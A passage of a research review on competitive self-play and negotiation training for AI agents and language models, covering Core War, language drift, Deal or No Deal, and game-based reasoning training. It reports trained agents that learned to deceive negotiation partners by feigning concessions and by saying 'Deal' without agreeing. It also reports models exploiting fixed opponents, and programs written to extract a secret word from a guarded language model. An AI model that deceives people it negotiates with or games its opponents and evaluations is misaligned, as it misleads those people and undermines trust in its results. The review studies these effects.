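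The programs used techniques from across computer science, such as search algorithms and statistical prediction of the opponent's path. The best pursuers were at least as good as human-written ones. But a control version of the model that wrote new programs without seeing any results also produced strong pursuers, and the differences between the methods could have been due to chance. Dharna and colleagues suspect that the model already knew how to solve such problems from textbooks and published code. If so, the contest mostly brought out existing human knowledge.

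Feedback mattered more in a second game, in which programs tried to get a secret word out of a guarded language model. Without feedback, the programs failed against the harder guards. With it, they beat six of the seven preset guards, but none beat the last, which combined several of the earlier defences. Different programs used different tricks, but the model writing them never combined all the tricks in one program.

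Kumar and colleagues used Core War, a contest from 1984. Two or more programs, called warriors, share the memory of a simulated computer, and each tries to make the others crash. GPT-4.1 mini, a language model, wrote new warriors and modified existing ones, and the simulator scored them. To preserve variety, the system kept the best warrior for each combination of memory use and number of parallel processes.

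Without this process, a warrior written by the model beat only 1.7% of human-written ones on average. The system then spent 1,000 steps optimising a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written warriors. Together, the optimised warriors could beat or tie 96.3% of those opponents. But a single one beat or tied only 27.9% on average, so each had learned mainly to handle the opponent it trained against.

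In 96 runs, Kumar and colleagues had the system create warriors over repeated rounds to compete with earlier winners. The new warriors became steadily better against human-written ones they had not met. Across the runs, warriors also came to behave more alike, even though their code stayed as varied as before. The change from round to round got smaller, which Kumar and colleagues attribute partly to the growing history of opponents.

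Core War can in principle run any computation, so the warriors had not run out of possible programs. An unlimited set of moves evidently doesn't guarantee a steady supply of new kinds of behaviour. The trend towards similar behaviour was weak, though, and appeared only when Kumar and colleagues combined many runs. More capable models might also find strategies that GPT-4.1 mini missed, although larger models brought no significant improvement in preliminary tests.

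### Who supplies the world

In all these experiments, people set the limits within which competition could produce something new.

| System | What training produced | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-seek | Strategies | Physics, objects, reward and boundary |
| POET | Obstacle courses and walkers | The two-dimensional world and the walking task |
| XLand | Agents that could play many games | The three-dimensional space from which the worlds and games came |
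| Car chase | Programs for both sides | The game, a simple starting program for each side and tests that new programs had to pass |
| Core War | Warriors | The simulated computer, its language, the scoring rule and the first warrior of each run |

People have also had to judge which novelties were worth keeping. EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s, could rewrite its own problem-solving rules. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) note that its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules. They think modern self-improving systems still lack reliable ways to evaluate themselves.

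Optimists see these as early limits. Evolution and human history produced general intelligence without anyone designing the tasks, and Leibo and colleagues argue that interaction between individuals and groups was a main cause. They note that solving one social problem often creates another. For example, a village that hires watchmen to protect a shared pasture then has to supervise the watchmen. They also suggest that humans avoided endless cycles because culture preserves old discoveries, somewhat as a training league preserves old opponents. On this view, a rich enough world with enough agents and a good enough memory could keep producing new abilities, and XLand is an early sign of this.

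But Leibo and colleagues themselves doubt that competition alone generates enough variety. Evolution also had a physical world that was already rich and consistent, and human societies can invent new institutions, whereas agents in a simulation can use only what its rules allow. Growing complexity also need not produce useful skills. Box surfing was an advance within hide-and-seek, but it is useless in any world where boxes don't slide by themselves.

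Kumar and colleagues suggest computer security as a practical application. It is probably a favourable one, because developers can run the actual software inside the training environment, so an attack that works there has a good chance of working elsewhere. Developers can't check a simulated war this way. Anyone who watches a video of box surfing can tell that the physics is wrong. If simulated governments discovered that a certain series of threats always made their rivals back down, developers would find it much harder to tell whether this was an insight into politics or a flaw in the simulated rivals. Longer training would make this even harder by giving agents more time to find such flaws.

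## Negotiating in language: when self-play loses human meaning

The rules of a board game fix what each move does, but the effect of a message depends on how its reader interprets it. Two copies of a program can therefore give a word any meaning and still work together perfectly. Language drift is the loss of ordinary human meaning in the messages of agents trained only on task reward. A program that learned to negotiate by self-play might be able to do so only in a language that others don't understand.

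### Why any code will do

Suppose a speaker has to tell a listener whether to hand over a book, a hat or a ball, and both score a point if the listener gets it right. There are six ways to match the words "book", "hat" and "ball" to the three items. The players can get a perfect score with any of them, including the five that differ from English, as long as they both use the same one.

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, built a larger version of this game. Each object has five properties with five possible values, and the prescribed language has one word for each of the 25 values. Any of the roughly 1.6 × 10²⁵ ways to match words to values would let the listener reconstruct the object. Two networks that learned the game from scratch hardly ever used a word in its prescribed meaning, yet they did almost as well on new objects as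 two that had first studied the prescribed words.

Lu and colleagues describe three forms of drift in agents that start out with human language. The agents may drop grammar, so that "is it a cat?" becomes "is cat?". They may change what words mean, so that "an old teaching" stands for an old man. Or their words may stop matching their actions, as when an agent agrees to one deal and then carries out another. In diplomacy, the third would probably do the most harm, because the sentences can look normal.

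### Deal or No Deal

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), from Facebook's AI lab, describes the best-known experiment on learning to negotiate in words. Two players chat to divide a shared set of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each has private values for the items that total 10 points, set so that both players can't get all 10. Each then separately enters the division they think they agreed on, and if the entries conflict, both score 0. They may also give up after ten turns, which scores 0. Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 negotiations between people, who reached a deal 80% of the time and averaged 6.0 points.

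Training had two stages, and the researchers also tested a form of planning during play:

1. A network learned to predict the words in the human negotiations. It wrote fluent English but gave in too easily.
2. The network then negotiated with a copy of itself, and updates reinforced what it had said in conversations that scored above average. Lewis and colleagues kept the copy fixed, because updating both sides made the conversations diverge from human language. After every four of these updates, they made one update on human conversations.
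3. During play, some versions drafted ten possible replies, simulated five ways the conversation might continue after each, and sent the reply with the best average result.

| Version | Score against the imitating network | Score against people | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 77% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67% |
| Imitation and planning | 7.3 | 5.2 | 72% |
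| Imitation, reinforcement learning and planning | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57% |

Reinforcement learning raised the model's average score by 1.7 points against the imitating network but lowered it by 0.4 against people. The version with both additions averaged a high 8.0 points when it reached a deal, and it outscored its human partners 4.6 to 4.2 overall. But people often walked away with nothing, although any deal would have given them at least as many points. The model tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, which training had rewarded because the imitating network usually gave in.

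Lewis and colleagues also found that their agents had learned to deceive. In one game, an agent valued the hats at 5 points each and everything else at zero. It first asked for the hats and all four books, then gave up the books as if this were a concession, and scored the full 10 points. Nobody had programmed this tactic. It is unclear whether the agent represented its partner's beliefs, since asking for too much and then retreating also works without a model of the other person.

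The agents still wrote in English, but they sometimes opened a message with "I agree" or "Deal" without agreeing, then made a counter-offer, which frustrated people. In the human conversations, messages that open this way usually come at the end, and partners rarely bargain further after them. The researchers suggest that the agents therefore learned that these openings help an offer succeed.

### The "secret language"

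Facebook's researchers reprogrammed their chatbots rather than shutting them down, as Sneha (2017) explained for the Indian fact-checking site Boom. News outlets had reported at the end of July 2017 that Facebook shut the bots down after they invented their own language. Netimperative reprinted part of the exchange, in which one bot wrote "i can i i everything else" and the other "balls have zero to me". The researchers' paper had already described the reprogramming in June as an ordinary design choice. They wanted a program that could negotiate with people. One researcher, quoted in Misbar's *Facebook Did Not Shut Down Chatbots Out of Panic* (2021), said, "Our interest was having bots who could talk to people."

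Some of the corrections were also slightly wrong. Several said that nobody had told the bots to use English, but the bots had learned from thousands of English conversations before they started practising. They lost their English during practice because the reward counted only points. The story still comes back, and in February Fortune (2026) compared it to alarmed headlines about bots supposedly discussing a secret language on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

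### How drift happens

Drift is hard to measure in a negotiation because no correct sentence exists to compare a message with. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) therefore uses translation. One network translates a French picture caption into English, and a second translates that English into German. Both train only on whether the German is right. The researchers check the English for drift by comparing it with a human English caption that the networks never see. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many words and short phrases it shares with a human one.

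| Training | English (BLEU) | German (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate training only | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Then only the second network trains on the task | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both train on the task | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Both, with a reward for matching the picture | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| Both, with a reward for fluent English | 23.6 | 27.7 |
| Both, with both rewards | 24.8 | 28.1 |

When both networks trained on the task alone, the German improved by 8 points and the English fell by 15. In one run, the English network came to use "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 test captions where the human version had "child". No training text used the word that way. The German network learned the new meaning too and correctly wrote "Kind".

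The experiment also helps explain the babble in the Facebook transcript. The first network was not rewarded for ending a message, so it tended to repeat the same word, and Lee and colleagues had to cap the length. It also used common words much less than people do, perhaps because they reveal little about which sentence is meant. It produced "to" in only 22% of the cases where a human translation had it, while rarer words became more frequent. A listener that trains alongside the speaker can adapt to both habits, so neither lowers the reward.

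### Keeping the language human

The simplest remedy is to train only one side. If the speaker stays fixed, its English cannot change, but in Lee and colleagues' game the German score was about 2 points lower than when both sides were trained. Fixing the partner instead, as Lewis and colleagues did, stops the two from inventing a code together, but the learner can still pick up odd habits that work on that particular partner, such as repeating a demand.

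Rewarding fluent English recovered most of the lost quality and also improved the German. But a fluent sentence can still have the wrong meaning. Lee and colleagues give the example of a network that should describe two elephants and a lion but sends a flawless sentence about democracy. They added a second reward based on how well a separate model could match the English message to the right picture. With both rewards, the English nearly returned to its original quality. Pictures work here because the captions describe visible things, but no picture could establish the meaning of a message such as "we would regard this as unacceptable."

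Lu and colleagues looked for a method that needs no such extra source. Seeded iterated learning repeats the following cycle:

1. Copy the current networks, called the students, to make teachers.
2. Train the teachers on the task for a short time, which makes them better at it and lets their language drift a little.
3. Have the teacher speaker write messages for many examples, and train the student speaker to imitate them for a limited number of steps.
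4. Let the student listener adjust to the new student speaker, and start again.

Seeded iterated learning relies on keeping the imitation short. A student with little time learns regular patterns more easily than odd habits, so it doesn't pick up much of the teacher's new drift. In most cycles, the student's English was more regular than its teacher's. In the translation game, ordinary joint training raised the German score by 11.3 points but lowered the English score by 10.2, while seeded iterated learning raised German by 12.6 and kept English at its original level.

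Mixing in training on human data, as Lewis and colleagues did, involved a trade-off in this game. A small weight on the human data still let the English drift, while a weight large enough to stop the drift left the German 0.9 to 3.6 points lower than with seeded iterated learning. Seeded iterated learning did not remove the cause of the drift either. When Lu and colleagues stopped it partway and went on with ordinary training, the English got worse at once. Rare words also continued to drift. A follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), reports that training with human data can collapse late in training, and that seeded iterated learning makes real human sentences less likely under the model. It combines the two methods to reduce both problems.

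He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, built a system that bargains over second-hand goods in three steps. A set of rules reduces each incoming message to a rough move, such as "propose 150 dollars". A network chooses the next move. Then the program finds a sentence that a person once wrote for a similar move in a similar situation and fills in the price. Reinforcement learning changes only the choice of moves, so the sentences can't turn into babble. According to He and colleagues, people reached deals with this system more often than with earlier ones and rated it more human-like. Cicero, the Diplomacy program, likewise planned its moves first and then wrote messages to fit them.

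The drawback is that somebody has to list the moves in advance. The program by He and colleagues has fewer than ten types of move. The people whose conversations it learned from also offered free delivery, asked the seller to throw in a few films with a DVD player, and mentioned a sick mother. The program can repeat such sentences, but its training reward depends only on the final price or similar simple measures, so it can't learn what a side offer is worth. In a political negotiation, new side offers may be the main way to reach an agreement.

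### Language models practising on themselves

These remedies date from a time when a network learned most of its English from a few thousand conversations or a collection of translated TED talks, far less text than a large language model has already learned from. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) returned to the game of dividing books, hats and balls with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and gave it no example negotiations. In each of up to ten rounds, two copies played 500 games, and the researchers trained the model further on the conversations that scored above average.

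They also varied the payoff by setting each player's reward to X + λY, where X is the player's own points and Y is the partner's. With λ = 0, players care only about their own points, as in the original game. With λ = 1, both receive the combined total, and with λ = −1 the game is zero-sum. Sixty online workers played 1,175 games with models taken from different stages of training under λ = 0 or λ = 1.

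| Reward | Score with a copy | Score with people | Deals with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own points (λ = 0) | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 4.9 | 13% → 77% |
| Both players' points (λ = 1) | 0.7 → 12.1 | 4.6 → 11.6 | 33% → 64% |
| Own points minus the partner's (λ = −1) | Always averages 0 | No full test | About 5% in preliminary tests |

The gains in the first two games carried over to play with people, and the model still wrote ordinary English, although earlier experience suggested that self-play needs human data to stay intelligible. Liao and colleagues suggest that ten rounds may be too few for the copies to adapt to each other, and that a language model, having learned from many writers, behaves somewhat like a varied population of partners. The method may also have helped, because the model imitated only its own better conversations, much like the students in seeded iterated learning.

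The model learned little about bargaining, however. Before training, two copies reached a deal in only 7% of games, because they made invalid offers or invented items. Most of the improvement came from learning to follow the rules. Among games with people that ended in a deal, Liao and colleagues found that scores did not rise with training. Even after training, only about half of the model's games with people in the own-points version ended in a deal that neither side could improve on without hurting the other. Training on 300 human games alone gave a score of 4.8 with people, about the same as ten rounds of self-play. Adding two rounds of self-play after the human games raised the score to 5.7. In the shared-points game, scores with people peaked and began to fall before the tenth round.

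Unlike Lewis and colleagues, Liao and colleagues found that self-play made the model more honest. In the own-points game, the share of the model's messages that misstated its values, offered impossible divisions or went back on an agreement fell from 27% to 6%. But a second language model counted these messages, and a player can ask for items that are worthless to it, as Lewis and colleagues' agent did, without misstating anything.

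In the zero-sum version, each player was supposed to enter the items it would receive itself, but the trained model learned to enter what the other player should receive. For example, if there were three books, two hats and a ball, and the players agreed that the first would get the books, a model playing first would enter the hats and the ball.

| Players | First player enters | Second player enters | Result |
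|---|---|---|---|
| Both follow the rules | 3 books | 2 hats, 1 ball | Valid deal |
| Both invert | 2 hats, 1 ball | 3 books | Valid deal, but with the items swapped |
| Only the first inverts | 2 hats, 1 ball | 2 hats, 1 ball | No deal, both score 0 |

Self-play did not correct the mistake because copies of the model that share it still get a valid deal. Liao and colleagues attribute the mistake to how rare deals were in this version of the game, which left few games to learn from. The model's English was fine, but the meaning it gave to official offers had drifted, so a fluency check would have missed the problem.

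### Sellers that train against other companies' models

In a much more recent test, *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026), Tabacof and Joglekar trained four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 model, from 2.3 to 31 billion parameters, to negotiate as sellers over contracts with seven to ten terms. The buyers were fixed models from OpenAI, so this is not self-play, but Lewis and colleagues also used a fixed partner as a safeguard. A formula computes the reward, mainly from the final contract. A separate training penalty discourages departures from the original model, much like the penalty that kept Diplomacy programs close to human play.

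The sellers then faced two buyers they had not trained with, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, in 1,152 negotiations each. A deal scores between 0 and 1, and failing to reach one carries a penalty of 0.3. Training with a low learning rate, meaning small updates, improved the smallest model by 0.001 and the largest by 0.078. Tripling the rate improved all four sizes by 0.04 to 0.09. At the higher rate, the 12-billion-parameter seller improved from 0.525 before training to 0.601. The two buyer models scored 0.515 and 0.504 when they played the seller, so the smaller model was ahead of them even before training.

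For the two larger sellers, most of the gain at the low rate came from the buyer's share, and the total value of the deals did not measurably change. At the higher rate, only about half came from the buyer.

The smallest model's language drifted when it was trained at ten times the low rate. Fragments of the computer-readable offer leaked into 92% of its messages, and 53% of its messages began with "I appreciate". Its average score still rose by 0.05. It scored 0.175 higher against GPT-5.6 Terra than against Claude Sonnet 5, a much larger gap than for other sellers of its size, and the buyers in its training had also been GPT models. The average therefore did not show that it had mainly learned to deal with one family of models. The drift also could not be detected from how far the model had moved from the original. The largest seller moved further and passed all four checks that the researchers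 had set in advance, while this one failed three.

Tabacof and Joglekar trained each version only once and did not test any seller on people. Their experiment suggests that reinforcement learning can improve how language models bargain with each other while their English stays readable, if the updates are moderate.

### Learning about the opponent during play

Another approach doesn't change the model's weights, so its language can't drift. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, let language models negotiate with the same opponent many times, over a price or an exchange of goods. They prove that for any strategy in these games, there is an opponent against which it earns at most a tiny fraction of what it could have earned, one divided by the number of messages the player could send. For example, an opponent might offer good terms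 only to someone who says one particular sentence.

Liu and colleagues' method adapts fictitious play, in which a player responds to the opponent's average past behaviour. A second copy of the language model reads the earlier negotiations, summarises the opponent's habits and plays the opponent's part. The first copy drafts several strategies, simulates the rest of the negotiation under each and uses the one that does best in simulation. Liu and colleagues report clear improvement over repeated games compared with other methods. Without such a method, two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did no better in the last five of 20 negotiations than in the first five.

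This addresses a weakness of self-play, which provides no information about the particular person on the other side. But the opponents here were also language models, and the method needs a record of earlier negotiations with the same opponent. Governments negotiate repeatedly, but seldom 20 times over similar stakes, and their leaders change in between.

### How much of an obstacle drift still is

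Unreadable messages are now a manageable problem. The large models in these studies started with good English and kept it through short or cautious training, and developers can spot unreadable text as soon as it appears. It is harder to rule out that normal-looking sentences have changed meaning, as happened with the inverted offers and the "Deal" that opened a counter-offer. In a crisis, much depends on phrases whose force comes from past use, such as a warning of "serious consequences". If two simulated governments learned that such warnings never lead to anything, or always do, their messages would still read like diplomacy.

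Only tests with people can reliably detect such shifts, and they are expensive. Liao and colleagues tested every other round of training on people to save money, even though their game had only three kinds of objects. Testing against models from several companies, as Tabacof and Joglekar recommend, is cheaper and exposed a seller that had adapted to one family of models. But those models have learned from much of the same text, so they may all misread a warning in the same way.

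## Training large language models on text games

The models in the negotiation experiments mostly trained on the game they would later play. Since at least 2024, researchers have also used self-play on text games to improve models' general reasoning, so that games could replace some of the training problems that people write. If small games could teach general strategic skill, developers might not need a war simulator. So far, gains on other tasks have been modest and uneven, and training tends to stall in games with free conversation.

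### One model in both roles

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained language models on three two-player games. Tic-tac-toe hides nothing from the players. In Kuhn poker, each player gets one of three cards and bets on having the higher one. In Simple Negotiation, the players trade goods such as wheat and wood without knowing how much the other values them. Training repeats this cycle:

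1. The program picks a game and describes the current position to the model in text, along with the role it is playing.
2. The model writes out its reasoning and then a move. The program carries out the move and asks the same model to reply in the other role, until the game ends.
3. The winner gets +1 and the loser −1. A draw gives both 0.
4. For each role in each game, the program keeps a running average b of the results, updated as b ← 0.95b + 0.05R, where R is the latest result. The advantage is R − b.
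5. An update makes everything the model wrote in that role, including the reasoning, more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

The roles need separate averages because one role usually has an edge. Suppose the first player in tic-tac-toe averages +0.3 and the second −0.3. The advantage of a win is then 0.7 for the first player and 1.3 for the second, and the advantage of a draw is −0.3 for the first and +0.3 for the second. A single average for both roles would always be about zero, because the winner's +1 cancels the loser's −1. The model would then get credit just for moving first.

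When Liu and colleagues removed the separate averages, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing within about 200 updates, and its score on mathematics fell from 35% to 12%.

### Gains on mathematics

Liu and colleagues tested the trained models on six sets of mathematics problems and two tests of science and general knowledge. The table shows average scores for Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter "base" model, which has been trained to predict text but not to follow instructions.

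| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0% |
| Kuhn poker against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 33.4% |
| Imitating 25,000 winning games by a larger model | 39.7% |
| Self-play on Simple Negotiation | 40.0% |
| Self-play on tic-tac-toe | 41.3% |
| Self-play on Kuhn poker | 43.4% |
| Self-play on all three games | 44.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems | 46.0% |
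| Mathematics problems, then self-play on all three games | 48.1% |

Self-play raised the average by 10.5 points with no mathematics problems in training, and two further runs with different random seeds gave similar results. Training directly on mathematics worked slightly better. Adding self-play afterwards gave another 2 points, though part of that gain may come from training for longer.

A comparison with training against a fixed opponent helps explain why self-play worked. When the model trained against Gemini, its win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its test scores did not improve. Liu and colleagues conclude that it had learned to exploit that opponent. In self-play, the model won only about half its games against a version of itself from 16 updates earlier, so the games stayed challenging as it improved.

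They also had GPT-4.1 look for reasoning patterns that appeared in both the games and the mathematics solutions. Late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72% of the poker games and 71% of the mathematics solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions, since few mathematics problems require them.

Models that already reasoned well gained much less. An 8-billion-parameter base model improved by 10.1 points, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned to reason at length, improved by 1.4, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 2.0. This suggests that part of the base models' gain came from learning to lay out their reasoning and give an answer in the required form. Before training, the average game lasted only 1.7 moves, probably because the model often made invalid ones. Liu and colleagues reply that training against a fixed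 opponent should have taught the same habits, yet it did not help. Their result rules out an explanation based only on learning the rules, but it does not show how much self-play improves a model that can already reason.

### When every game ends the same way

Tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker have only a few legal moves, whereas players talk freely in the three games that Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied in *Breaking the Impasse*. In Don't Say It, each player tries to trick the other into saying a secret word. In Two Dollar, the players bargain over two dollars while following secret instructions. The third game is a version of Simple Negotiation with five goods. *Breaking the Impasse* found that training can stall because the games all start to end in the same way.

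They measure this with match entropy, which is close to 1 if wins, draws and losses are equally common and 0 if every game ends alike:

H = −(1/log 3) × (p_win log p_win + p_draw log p_draw + p_loss log p_loss).

Suppose 96% of games are draws, 2% are wins and 2% are losses. Then H is 0.18. The running average is 0, so a draw has an advantage of 0 − 0 = 0 and the model learns nothing from it. In a batch of 128 games, the model would learn from only about five. If every game ended in a draw, it would learn nothing. The same happens if the first player always wins, because that role's average climbs to +1 and another win has an advantage of 1 − 1 = 0.

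The usual training statistics can hide a decline in a model's play. When Wang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model on Simple Negotiation with SPIRAL's method, its average reward and the length of its games rose normally, but its win rate against a fixed outside opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, fell. The higher reward probably reflects fewer penalties for badly formatted moves, since wins and losses cancel out in self-play.

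The scoring rule may contribute to the stall. Two traders can usually both gain from an exchange, but in this game the player with the more valuable goods wins. A trade that helps both equally brings neither closer to winning, and a player who understands the rule should refuse any trade that helps the other side more, so two such players may agree on very little. In Liao and colleagues' zero-sum version of a game about dividing books, hats and balls, people and the model also rarely reached a deal.

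### Restoring the signal

Wang and colleagues propose a repair called DEPT, which changes the baseline when results become too uniform:

1. The program keeps two running averages for each role. The fast one gives the latest result a weight of 50%, and the slow one gives it 5%.
2. It calculates λ = (1 − tanh|fast − slow|) × √(1 − H). This is close to 1 if the averages have stopped moving and nearly all games end alike, and close to 0 if outcomes are varied.
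3. The new baseline is (1 − λ) × slow + λ × V. For the most common outcome, V is the highest value that the fast average has ever reached. For the other outcomes, it is the lowest.

In the example with 96% draws, both averages are 0 and λ is 0.91. If the fast average has ranged from −0.3 to +0.3 so far, the advantages change as follows:

| Outcome | Share of games | Ordinary advantage | Advantage with DEPT |
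|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 2% | +1.00 | +1.27 |
| Draw | 96% | 0.00 | −0.27 |
| Loss | 2% | −1.00 | −0.73 |

A win is still better than a draw, and a draw is still better than a loss. But each draw now pushes the model away from what it just did, so it starts trying other things.

Wang and colleagues tested the 4-billion-parameter model against GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The table shows its average win rate. Draws do not count as wins, so a model with a 32% win rate may have lost fewer than 68% of its games.

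| Game | Untrained | SPIRAL | DEPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't Say It | 3.4% | 45.9% | 56.7% |
| Two Dollar | 1.6% | 27.7% | 34.1% |
| Simple Negotiation | 1.0% | 16.8% | 32.4% |
| Simple Negotiation, harder version | 0.1% | 12.6% | 15.4% |

The comparison on Simple Negotiation gives SPIRAL an advantage. Wang and colleagues used the best version of each older method, because those methods got worse during training, but used the final version of DEPT.

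But the last row weakens the result. In the normal game, the goods keep the same order of value, so ore is always worth more than wheat. The harder version draws the values at random for each game and allows six turns instead of ten. DEPT's win rate fell by half, and its lead over SPIRAL shrank from 15.5 points to 2.8. The model may have learned mostly which goods to ask for, and much less about how to work out what the other side wants, which is usually the skill that matters in a real negotiation.

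Even the stall depends on the details of the game. SPIRAL's negotiation specialist won 39% of its games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, but Wang and colleagues' run of SPIRAL won only 15% against the smaller Flash-Lite. Wang and colleagues write that SPIRAL had reduced the game from five goods to two, although Liu and colleagues describe it as having five.

DEPT also can't distinguish a model that is stuck from one that has mastered the game. Two perfect players always draw at tic-tac-toe, so the averages would stop moving, the entropy would be 0, and DEPT would penalise perfect play. The negotiators' falling win rate against Gemini shows that they were stuck. A developer therefore needs an outside opponent to judge when to intervene, and nobody has a reliable one for a simulated war.

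Another possible remedy is to train against past versions of the model, as AlphaStar's league did. Matches against weaker or differently skilled versions would probably produce more varied results. Neither SPIRAL nor DEPT does this, since the current model always plays both roles.

### Rewarding reasoning that looks abstract

A win or a loss does not show whether the reasoning behind it would be useful elsewhere. In Kuhn poker, "King usually wins, so bet" may work as well as a calculation of expected value, but only the calculation could help with a mathematics problem. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, therefore had GPT-4 grade the reasoning in SPIRAL's three games, and changed the advantage to

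new advantage = game advantage × φ + 0.2 × ψ.

The number φ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how abstract and clearly structured the reasoning is and how much it relies on general principles. The number ψ runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning deepens, adapts and stays consistent during a game.

The first term multiplies a player's game advantage by φ, in losses as well as wins. For fully abstract reasoning, the term is 0.7 after a win with an advantage of 0.7 and −1.3 after a loss with an advantage of −1.3. For reasoning tied to the game, it is 0 in both cases. The first term therefore favours abstract reasoning only to the extent that it wins games, and only ψ rewards a way of reasoning regardless of the result.

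The best-known gain is on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), where Qwen3-4B-Base improved from 10% to 20%, or from three to six of the 30 questions. If all the questions were equally hard, two models that each solve 15% on average would differ by three or more questions about a third of the time. When Feng and colleagues raised the weight on ψ from 0.01 to 0.3, the model solved 5, 3, 4, 6 and 7 questions. They report results for a weight of 0.2 because it did best overall on these same tests, which probably makes the gains look a little larger than they are.

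STRATAGEM's results also raise doubts about SPIRAL's. Feng and colleagues ran SPIRAL's published code on the same base model and games:

| Average over the same eight tests | Untrained | SPIRAL | STRATAGEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 34.0% | 44.5% | – |
| Feng and colleagues | 33.1% | 37.5% | 43.3% |

SPIRAL's gain in the second run was less than half the original one. SPIRAL did no better than the untrained model on AIME 2024, and it did worse on the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions test, scoring 45% against 50%. STRATAGEM's average was also slightly below the figure Liu and colleagues reported for SPIRAL. Feng and colleagues apparently counted one attempt per question, while Liu and colleagues averaged 32 attempts on the competition tests, so the original figures are less noisy. But Wang and colleagues also averaged 32 attempts on the AIME, and they found no gain there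 when they trained SPIRAL on their three conversation games. The size of SPIRAL's effect seems to depend heavily on the games and the training set-up.

Another risk of grading reasoning with a language model is that the trained model might learn to sound abstract. Five human graders who did not know which model had written which text rated STRATAGEM's reasoning as more abstract than SPIRAL's, by 4.06 to 3.24 on a five-point scale. Claude and Gemini mostly agreed with GPT-4's grades. But the human and model graders all judged the text, which can look rigorous and still contain errors. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples of good reasoning, a player with the lowest card writes that folding has "0 expected loss" and that calling risks two chips. Folding is the right choice, but the calculation is inconsistent, because the two chips include one already in the pot, which folding also loses.

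### Working with other models

*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-4B on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, to test whether games improve how models work together. The method also compares each result with an average for the same role, but it calculates the advantage turn by turn, so a reward in the middle of a game affects only the moves that led up to it.

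Yuan and colleagues then tested the model alone, in a debate system where several copies argue for different answers and a judge decides, and in AutoGen, where several copies cooperate on a solution. The table compares the untrained model with one trained on all three games. The average covers seven tests, including AIME 2024 and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Setting | Average | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond |
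|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 60.7% → 62.8% | 36.7% → 33.3% | 39.4% → 34.9% |
| Debate | 72.5% → 76.0% | 40.0% → 46.7% | 37.9% → 45.5% |
| AutoGen | 79.1% → 82.2% | 56.7% → 66.7% | 47.5% → 50.0% |

On the two hardest tests, the trained model did worse alone but better in both multi-agent systems. This fits the idea that it had learned to respond to others more than to solve problems. Yuan and colleagues also found that in the debate system on GPQA-Diamond, mistakes such as ignoring another agent's input or straying from the task fell by 11.5%, while problems such as formatting errors and repetition fell by about 7%.

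The evidence is still limited. The 10-point gain on AIME is again three questions out of 30. Yuan and colleagues suggest that cooperative games prepare a model for cooperative systems and competitive games prepare it for debate, but the results only partly support this. In AutoGen, a model trained only on Hanabi and one trained only on Kuhn poker both averaged 81.5%.

MARSHAL supports SPIRAL's finding about fixed opponents. A model trained against a fixed expert at tic-tac-toe became better at tic-tac-toe than the self-play version, but worse at Connect Four. One trained against a fixed expert at Kuhn poker scored zero in every game that wasn't a form of poker. For building broad skill, a fixed expert can be a worse opponent than a copy of the model that improves along with it.

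### Small models and little practice

The models in these experiments had 4 to 8 billion parameters. A 31-billion-parameter seller also improved in Tabacof and Joglekar's negotiation experiment, but it trained against fixed buyers and on contracts rather than games. Larger models might explore conversation games better and stall less often. But they usually start with strong reasoning, and models that could already reason made only small gains, so larger models may have little left to learn from simple games.

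The models also had very little practice. SPIRAL's standard run used 400 updates with 128 samples each, or about 51,000 samples. Even if each sample were a whole game, AlphaGo Zero's shorter run had nearly a hundred times as many. The long plateau in hide-and-seek suggests that a stall within 400 updates is weak evidence of a lasting limit. But each game takes far more compute when a language model plays it. SPIRAL's run with the 4-billion-parameter model took about 25 hours on eight H100 chips. Liu and colleagues also found that the gains levelled off with longer training, and they leave open whether the approach works in more complex, open-ended environments.

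In their own comparison, models trained by self-play on games did worse at bargaining than an ordinary instruction-tuned model without that training. On Simple Negotiation, the instruction-tuned model won 46% of its games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model trained on all three games won 33%, and a model trained only on Simple Negotiation won 39%. Across six games, three of which it had not trained on, the model trained on all three games won 59.5% on average, compared with 57.6% for the instruction-tuned model.

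## Simulated crises: who sets the rules and the payoffs

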